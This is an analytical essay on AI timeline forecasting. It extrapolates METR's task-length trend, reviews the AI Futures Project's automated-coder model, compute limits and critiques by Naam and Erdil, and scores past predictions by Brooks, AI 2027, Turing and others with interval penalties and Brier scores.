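Suppose the threshold is a task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, so it has to grow by a factor of 167, or 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches a working year in about 30 months, in mid-2028, and if each takes seven months, it gets there in mid-2030.

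Raising the threshold to a 40-year career, or 80,000 hours, adds another 5.3 doublings, which moves the date only to 2030 at the faster pace or 2033 at the slower one.

The 2,000-hour threshold would be 50 years away if each doubling took almost seven years, and 100 years away if each took more than 13. The slowest estimate of the trend so far is one doubling every seven months.

### Why a working year is not AGI

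A system with a 2,000-hour horizon would still be short of AGI, possibly far short, because it would fail half of its attempts at tasks of that length. An employer might want 99% success, and on the curve above, a model with a 12-hour horizon is that reliable only on tasks of about three and a half minutes. Reaching 99% on year-long tasks would take about 15 doublings instead of 7.4, which would happen by early 2031 if each doubling takes four months, or by late 2034 if each takes seven. These estimates are rough. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more tasks and would be very sensitive to faulty ones.

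METR's tasks are also much tidier than most work. Each one is self-contained, with clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. Managers, by contrast, often have to decide what needs doing, and may not find out for months whether they were right. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when it is graded by automatic tests.

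The judgment tasks in METR's November update are a better test of this. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed to be useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But according to Newsroom America, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is real progress, though two such ratings aren't enough to fit a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

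The measure includes no physical work, so the trend cannot be used to predict when HLMI will arrive, although this matters less for a superintelligence that exists only as software. The measure also mostly leaves out learning on the job, because each task starts afresh. An AI could complete many separate year-long projects without improving from one to the next.

The most serious complaint is that the trend doesn't describe real work even in software. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own staff gave to AI. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's chart with a general capability score were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

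Part of that gap comes from whose working time is measured. Naam acknowledges that an expert in a field may be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, so the same work counts as a much shorter task when timed on a company's own experts. If the full tenfold difference applies, the remaining gap is a factor of three or four, which is about two doublings, or eight months at the recent pace.

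His evidence on growth matters more. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal figure rose far more slowly than METR's trend implied. Five months is too short to establish a new rate, and employees may have started giving AI harder work. But these are the tasks a forecaster cares about, and if AI keeps improving slowly at them for another year or two, METR's chart will be a poor guide to when AI can do a researcher's job.

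### From task length to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project has the most developed method for turning METR's trend into a milestone. The milestone is the automated coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model gets there through effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so that doubling efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips. The steps are:

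1. Estimate from past models how the time horizon rises with effective compute.
2. Choose the horizon an automated coder would need.
3. Work out how much effective compute that horizon implies.
4. Project effective compute forward until it reaches that amount, allowing for AI's own contribution to research.

The second step is largely a guess, and it has already changed a lot. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

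Two changes roughly account for that shift. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new pace. The shorter doubling time saves another month and a half on every remaining doubling. The second change deserves more weight because it came from new measurements, while the first was a judgment about one model.

By August the forecasters had become less committed to the time horizon method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it has "huge weaknesses" and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other ways to set the effective compute required. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, their favourite, uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI.

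The group extrapolates uplift minus one, where uplift is how many times as fast AI makes engineers, because an uplift of one means AI gives no help. Suppose AI makes engineers twice as fast today, an automated coder would make them 17 times as fast, and uplift minus one doubles every six months. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 16, which takes four doublings, or two years. Uplift is more directly related to the milestone than task length is, but most estimates of it come from the engineers themselves, who may not know how long the work would have taken without AI. After the group added the new methods, its dates became only slightly earlier.

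### The argument over curve shapes

A steady doubling time gives an exponential curve, but the AI Futures Project has also given substantial weight to curves on which each doubling takes less time than the last. In one version of the timelines model it published with its AI 2027 scenario in 2025, each doubling was 10% shorter than the one before.

The blogger titotal criticized this choice at length in June 2025. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. This makes the forecast surprisingly insensitive to what AI can do today. The curve reaches 2,000 hours in about 22 months from a 12-hour horizon and in about 36 months from a one-second horizon, a difference of only about 15 months. With a steady doubling every four months, the difference would be more than five years. titotal also argued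 that the curve didn't fit METR's past data.

The forecasters replied publicly, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but they kept the possibility of an accelerating curve. They reason that an AI which can do any coding task people can, however long it takes, has no finite horizon. If such a system ever exists, the measured horizon must at some point have risen faster than any exponential. That seems right, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts, and a fixed 10% gives only one of many possible curves.

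METR's own data support titotal's view of the past trend. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fits much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. The later data show faster growth, but a single increase in the growth rate in 2024 could explain that as well as continuous acceleration could. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues conceded that people strongly disagree about the curve's shape and that the choice can lead to vastly different predictions. A forecaster who uses an accelerating curve should also publish the result for a plain exponential.

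### METR's report from inside Anthropic

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's model erred in the other direction, by underestimating how much AI would speed up AI progress. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. They estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them, and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

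In response, they kept only the simulated futures in which AI had already produced that acceleration, and they also extended several recent trends in a simpler way. Most of these methods gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher, a stage beyond the automated coder. But the methods aren't independent checks, since several start from the same estimate by METR or from Anthropic's reports about itself.

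According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That would make the recent pace less likely to last, since spending can't grow this fast indefinitely.

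thezvi asks why it took a METR report to make people believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. It's a fair question, though a company's claims about its own products deserve less trust than an outside assessment, even a heavily redacted one.

### Biological anchors

Before there were measured series like METR's, the main quantitative method started with comparisons to the brain. In her 2020 report on biological anchors for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using comparisons that included the brain and evolution benchmarks Davidson later tried. To estimate when companies could afford that much, she projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the amount companies would be willing to spend. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

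The method's weakness is that nobody knows how the brain's computation relates to the computation needed to train an AI, so the date depends mostly on how much weight the forecaster gives each comparison.

Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model kept the projections of computing and algorithms and added gradual automation. Forecasters can now measure what AI systems do, so they have less need for an analogy with the brain. The AI Futures Project, for example, still projects effective compute but uses measured abilities to estimate how much is needed. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of compute-based models now fall in the 2030s. According to Mother Jones, Cotra, who now works at METR, told readers in autumn 2026 that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

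### Why the trends might bend

The growth behind these trends is expensive. As of early 2025, the computing power used to train the largest models was increasing more than fourfold a year, while the best chips were getting only about 35% faster a year. The rest had to come from buying more chips or running them for longer. If a training run costs $10 billion in 2028 and the cost triples every year, a run in 2032 will cost $810 billion. Few investors could pay that without enormous revenue from AI, and the chips would also need factories and power stations that take years to build. Growth at this rate probably can't last much beyond 2030.

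Some slowing could come sooner. A blog post also titled *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent increase at about tenfold a year but predicts a slower pace once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent gains, uses a sizable share of computing power. While that share was small, companies could increase it quickly without many more chips. Even Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in training compute and human labour to slow, before accounting for AI's help with research.

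Better algorithms were roughly tripling what each unit of computing power could do each year, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year, or 3.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months over the same period, each of its doublings takes about 1.2 doublings of effective compute. If companies then stopped adding chips, found no better algorithms, and only replaced old chips with ones that are 35% faster each year, the horizon would double every 2.8 years and take about 20 years to go from 12 hours to 2,000. For it to take 50 years, effective compute would have to grow by only about 13% a year.

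This calculation assumes that the relationship between horizon and effective compute stays the same. It might change if longer tasks need data that nobody has, because extra compute would then help less. The timing also weakens any argument that relies on limits after 2030. At the four-month pace, the 2,000-hour horizon arrives two years before those limits apply, and at the seven-month pace it arrives at about the same time.

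Ege Erdil made a more complete case for slower progress in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI on multi-decade timelines. He argues that AI lags humans most in abilities people find effortless, such as perception, common sense and staying on task over a long period, so impressive results in mathematics and code make AI seem closer to human ability than it is. Past breakthroughs came with vast increases in computing power, and cost and energy will allow only a few more increases on that scale. He also doubts that AI researchers could compensate with better software alone, because their experiments would need computing power too.

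Erdil's argument about computing power still seems good. His argument about staying on course has weakened since he wrote, because tasks of a day or more are now within reach for AI, at least in software. But METR's results on judgment and Naam's figures from inside companies are roughly what Erdil would have predicted, and they suggest that on work with no clear test of success, AI may improve more slowly than the main chart shows.

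Erdil's forecast is also much shorter than 50 to 100 years. His median for AI that can do all remote work was around 2045, which is 19 years from 2026. Someone who accepts his whole argument would still need another reason to add about 30 years and reach 2076, the start of the 50-to-100-year range.

### What the long horizon requires

A defender of 50 to 100 years can try to derive that forecast from the trend. The table shows when AI reaches tasks of 2,000 hours, starting first from the METR figure and then from Naam's figure for real work at OpenAI, which is 12.9 doublings below 2,000 hours.

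| Each doubling takes | From 12 hours at 50% success, February 2026 | From 16 minutes at 80% success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2028 | 2031 |
| 7 months | 2030 | 2034 |
| 1 year | 2033 | 2039 |
| 2 years | 2040 | 2052 |
| 4 years | 2055 | 2078 |
| 7 years | 2077 | 2116 |

Starting from real work helps a defender of the 50-to-100-year forecast, but doublings would still have to take about four years each. Limits on chips and power could slow progress that much in the 2030s, but they would have to take effect almost at once, because each year at the recent pace uses up three doublings. The shape of the curve so far doesn't help the defender much either. METR sees no sign of the growth levelling off, and it notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

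A defender of the long forecast could instead accept that AI will soon complete year-long software projects and argue that *g*, the gap between that point and superintelligence, is 45 years or more. This is more plausible than a near halt in the trend, because METR's tasks leave out so much. But the defender has to name an ability that the projects don't require and explain why it would take decades to develop. Continual learning is a weaker candidate than it first appears. An engineer on a year-long project has to remember in December what went wrong in March, so an AI that finishes the project has either learned from experience or can manage with written notes. Judgment about which problems are worth working on is a better candidate, since an AI could follow a year-long plan very well and still be poor at choosing one.

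A defender of the 50-to-100-year forecast also has to explain why systems that can do a year of engineering work wouldn't speed up the search for whatever is missing. The obvious reason is limits on experiments, which could make the speedup much smaller than the AI Futures Project expects. But those limits would have to hold for decades, even as computers improve.

Sarma and colleagues suggest revisiting the assumptions behind longer timelines once AI can independently complete software projects that last several weeks. If it doubles every four months, the 50% horizon on METR's tasks would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in early 2027. An 80% success rate on the messier projects that companies run would be more convincing, but on Naam's figures that is still about eight doublings away.

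## Scoring a forecast as its dates pass

A forecast that superintelligence will arrive between 2076 and 2126 would be wrong if it arrived in the 2030s, but nobody can confirm the forecast before 2076, when many of the people making it now will be dead. Scoring the stages tests the forecast sooner, because someone who expects the last stage to end in 2101 should also have a view about what AI will be able to do in 2030.

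For each early stage, the forecaster has to write down a date or a probability, and a test of whether AI has completed it. The test is easy to get wrong. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives an example. Its author predicted in January 2026 that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After news that AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, the author decided the prediction had failed, then looked again and found the case more ambiguous.

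### The trouble with "no earlier than"

Most of Brooks's 2018 predictions are lower limits, like the one about the dog-like robot. A prediction of "no earlier than 2030" is wrong if the event happens in 2029, but it isn't marked wrong if the event happens centuries later.

His Mars predictions show how generous this is. In 2018 he wrote that people on Mars would not use previously landed cargo before 2032, and that there would be no permanent colony before 2036. Brooks now calls both dates "wildly optimistic", yet he still expects to mark the predictions "not wrong" when those years come. The State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions every year, says that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". That is a little harsh, since an early arrival would still prove Brooks wrong, but no delay could.

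One repair is to add a latest date. Brooks did this for dexterous robot hands, which he expects to be generally available between 2030 and 2040. Statisticians score such an interval with a penalty:

penalty = width of the interval + (2/*α*) × years by which the event misses it

Here *α* is the probability the forecaster assigns to dates outside the interval. Brooks didn't state one, so suppose he was 80% confident, which makes *α* 0.2 and adds ten points for each year he misses by. If the hands arrive in 2035, his penalty is 10. If they arrive in 2043, it is 10 + 30 = 40. A forecast of 2030 to 2130 would have a penalty of 100 in both cases, because the score penalizes wide intervals even when they contain the date. A "no earlier than" claim is an interval with no upper end, so its penalty is infinite.

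The other repair is to give probabilities for several dates and use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred by then, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Suppose three people forecast when a robot will first be able to find its way around any ordinary home, stairs included:

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | Score if it arrives in 2029 | Score if it arrives in 2037 | Score if it arrives after 2040 |
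|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 80% | 90% | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 20% | 45% | 70% | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Late | 5% | 15% | 30% | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

A fourth person who said only "no earlier than 2030" would be right in both of the last two columns, and their forecast would not distinguish between the two.

Exaggerating doesn't help under this rule. If someone believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Using several dates also treats near misses more fairly than a single deadline does. In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. A year later it graded this a miss, but the prediction came true after that. A forecaster who had given probabilities for 2024, 2026 and 2028 would have scored badly only on the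 first date or two.

### Brooks's record since 2018

In his mid-2026 review, Brooks settled seven predictions before their dates had passed. In six of them he had predicted that something would happen no earlier than 2027 or 2028, and he is probably right to count all six as correct. In the seventh he had set a deadline, predicting that tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, and that prediction failed.

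Brooks's predictions about AI and robots are more relevant to a long forecast. In 2018 he expected a conversational agent that had long-term context and didn't fall into repetitive patterns to be in a laboratory no earlier than 2023 and in use in 2025. In January 2024 he thought ChatGPT had achieved half of this, because it no longer repeated itself but had no lasting memory. In January 2026 he said of the whole prediction, "I was too optimistic".

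For a robot that can navigate almost any American home, he predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He has seen no demonstration that copes with clutter and even a single step, so he says the two product dates are "in real danger". That is an odd description of lower limits, because a late robot can't make them wrong. He seems to think of them as best guesses.

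If Brooks's other dates were also best guesses, he was too optimistic about most of the robots on his list. He gave 2028 as the earliest date for robots that help elderly people with several physical tasks and for robots that carry a parcel from the van into the house. He now thinks the elder-care robots are much further away and doubts that anyone will deploy the delivery robots this decade. This is decent evidence that physical skills take longer than even a well-known sceptic expected, but weaker evidence about superintelligence.

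Critics accuse Brooks of scoring his own predictions leniently, and they have some grounds. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for developments that look like what he said would take much longer but aren't what people had promised. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo already offers this, so on an ordinary reading he was wrong by at least six years. Brooks objects that Waymo's cars aren't truly driverless, because remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light and gig workers come out to shut doors that passengers leave open.

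But he agreed to count cars with remote helpers for a different prediction, that such services wouldn't reach 50 big cities before 2028. He would be right about that under either definition, since Waymo was aiming for only ten cities by the end of 2026. He kept the strict definition where relaxing it would have made him wrong.

His strictness can also count against him, though. Chatbots now keep notes on earlier conversations, so a lenient judge might have credited his prediction about the conversational agent. The simplest remedy would be to publish two scores for every disputed case, one based on the literal wording and one on what he says he meant, or to have someone else score the forecast.

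A scorecard also covers only the claims that its author attached dates to. Brooks's worst miss in AI was probably his remark that programs able to understand and improve code weren't even in the same galaxy. He made it in an essay rather than in the table, so it has never counted against his score.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has the best-documented record on the other side. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were later.

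In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025 by comparing the pace of actual progress with the predicted pace, where 100% means that the two match. They put the overall pace at about 65%. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October instead of June, but its annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

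The 65% depends on how one averages the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them by topic first, which gives 58% to 66%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power and they didn't want that topic to dominate. Averaging the 15 individually gives 75%, with a median of 84%. They also reported two figures for time horizons, which were at 104% of the pace of a central run of their 2025 model but only 66% of the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

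The story's final acceleration begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would begin after 32 months, at the end of 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved both dates another six to twelve months later because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%, and used 75% as their working figure. Part of the rise from 65% came from changes in scoring. They had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, on which the scenario had done badly, along with some predictions about computing power, and had changed how they graded AI's speed-up of software research. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors says the very low grade for that speed-up mostly reflects a change of mind about its absolute size rather than its growth rate.

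The group changed its assessment again in November. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's estimate from inside Anthropic is right, AI's acceleration of AI research is five months ahead of the story's timeline. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI suggest the opposite. Both could be accurate for a while, but one of them is a poor guide to later progress.

Even a grade of 65% counts against a long forecast. For the scenario's superintelligence to arrive in 2076 instead of at the end of 2027, events would have to move at an average of about 5% of the scenario's pace. A defender of the long forecast can reply that the early predictions were the easy ones. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), which found the scenario's predictions for August 2025 essentially fulfilled a month late, also says that these were the easiest to verify. The reply is a good one, because stretching the scenario's timeline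 assumes that its later steps are the right steps, and nothing that happened in 2025 could test that.

Bolder predictions did much worse. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as "mostly false". Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that year to one of OpenAI's reasoning models solving a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question in mathematics. None did, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.36.

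### Experts and benchmarks

Experts who expect slower progress have made large errors too. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters in its 2022 tournament had also underestimated progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported reaching it in July 2025. The two forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

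People who expected rapid progress were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the outcomes with the forecasts of 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecast was too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, when the result was 82%) and too high for SWE-bench Verified (88%, when the result was 81%).

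They did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

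People who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI points out that someone can have a long timeline without expecting slow progress on benchmarks if they think benchmarks measure little of what AGI needs. Ege Erdil is one example. So a good score on benchmark questions is little reason to trust someone's date for AGI, whether it is 2030 or 2090. The stages can test the long forecast only if its supporters and critics would give them very different probabilities.

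Scoring a forecast's inputs can also reveal an error long before its final date. According to a retrospective on Cotra's biological anchors, quoted by a reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, her estimates of computing prices and company spending were close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the figure for frontier AI was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold. Someone who checked the assumed rate in 2022 could have moved the forecast date for AGI earlier.

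### Predictions from 1950 onwards

Few forecasts of 50 years or more have come due. One that has is Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that in about fifty years a computer would converse by text so well that, after five minutes, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it as the machine. No computer could do this in 2000. GPT-4 met Turing's threshold about 74 years after his prediction, in an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2024, where people took it for a human 54% of the time.

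In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, Turing said it would take at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance in the test with no questions barred. This test was much harder than the one in his 50-year forecast of 1950, so he wasn't revising that estimate. He gave only an earliest date, so the forecast can't be confirmed until 2052.

Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. By 1985 he was plainly wrong. A pessimist who had said "not before 1985" would have been right, because that prediction could fail only if somebody built such machines early. Predictions with a deadline fail whenever the date passes without the machines being built, so any list of failed AI predictions will contain more optimists than it should.

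Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and published their analysis in 2012. Over a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is soon enough to interest an audience but long enough that few people will remember to check. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, but AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

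Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau claim that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. If the claim were true, predicted dates would cluster shortly before the end of each predictor's life expectancy. They found no such pattern, so dismissing a short timeline as a wish to live forever requires other evidence.

### Revising the long forecast in 2030

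The five-stage example can't be revised as it stands. Each stage takes at least ten years, so the forecaster assigns zero probability to finishing one between 2026 and 2030. The forecaster therefore learns nothing if no stage is finished by then. If one is finished, the forecast has failed, and the forecaster can't use it to work out what to believe instead.

The forecaster can loosen it by treating the average of 15 years as if it came from watching researchers finish two stages in 30 years. If they finish *k* more stages in the five years from 2026 to 2030, the new estimate is:

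years per stage = (30 + 5)/(2 + *k*)

Multiplying this by the number of stages left gives the time remaining from the start of 2031. The last column is for a forecaster who accepts that language was already complete in 2026, which leaves four stages.

| Stages finished, 2026–2030 | Years per stage | End date with five stages | End date with four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 15 | 2101 | 2086 |
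| None | 17.5 | 2118 | 2101 |
| One | 11.7 | 2077 | 2066 |
| Two | 8.8 | 2057 | 2048 |

Five years without a finished stage adds 15 to 17 years to the forecast, and one finished stage takes off 20 to 24. These amounts depend on how much the forecaster trusts the original estimate. Someone twice as confident could start from four stages in 60 years, and then one finished stage would move the five-stage date to 2083 instead of 2077. The formula counts only how many stages researchers finish, so it works whatever order they take them in. A forecaster who drops the dexterity stage should do so before starting the count. Otherwise, another five years without dexterous robots would push the date back because of a stage the forecaster considers unnecessary.

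Faster research should also bring the forecast date closer, even if no stage is finished. Suppose that in 2030, with 70 years left in the original forecast, outside assessors find that AI has doubled the pace of research for several years. If the doubling applies to all the remaining work, the remaining time halves to 35 years and the date moves from 2101 to 2066. If it applies to only half the work, the date becomes 2083. A forecaster who has already moved the date earlier because of finished stages shouldn't count the same acceleration again. By contrast, a five-year ban on training frontier models would delay the date by about five years.

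The length of real tasks is a cleaner test. If Naam's 16-minute figure for OpenAI doubles every four years, roughly the rate that a trend-based case for the long forecast needs, it will be about half an hour at the end of 2030, and critics of that forecast should be much less confident. If it doubles every seven months, it will be close to 38 hours, and the long forecast will depend almost entirely on the gap between year-long tasks and superintelligence.

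Some observations change how much weight to give the long forecast, without changing its date. Take the two-job test for continual learning. The formula that gave that stage a 38% chance of success within 15 years gives it 17% by the end of 2030. Suppose a rival short forecast gives 60%, and a reader starts with 40% confidence in the long forecast and 60% in the short one. If AI passes the test, confidence in the long forecast becomes:

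(0.4 × 0.17)/(0.4 × 0.17 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 16%

If AI fails, the same calculation with 83% and 40% gives 58%. Both forecasters should publish their percentages now, because by 2030 each will be tempted to say they expected the result.
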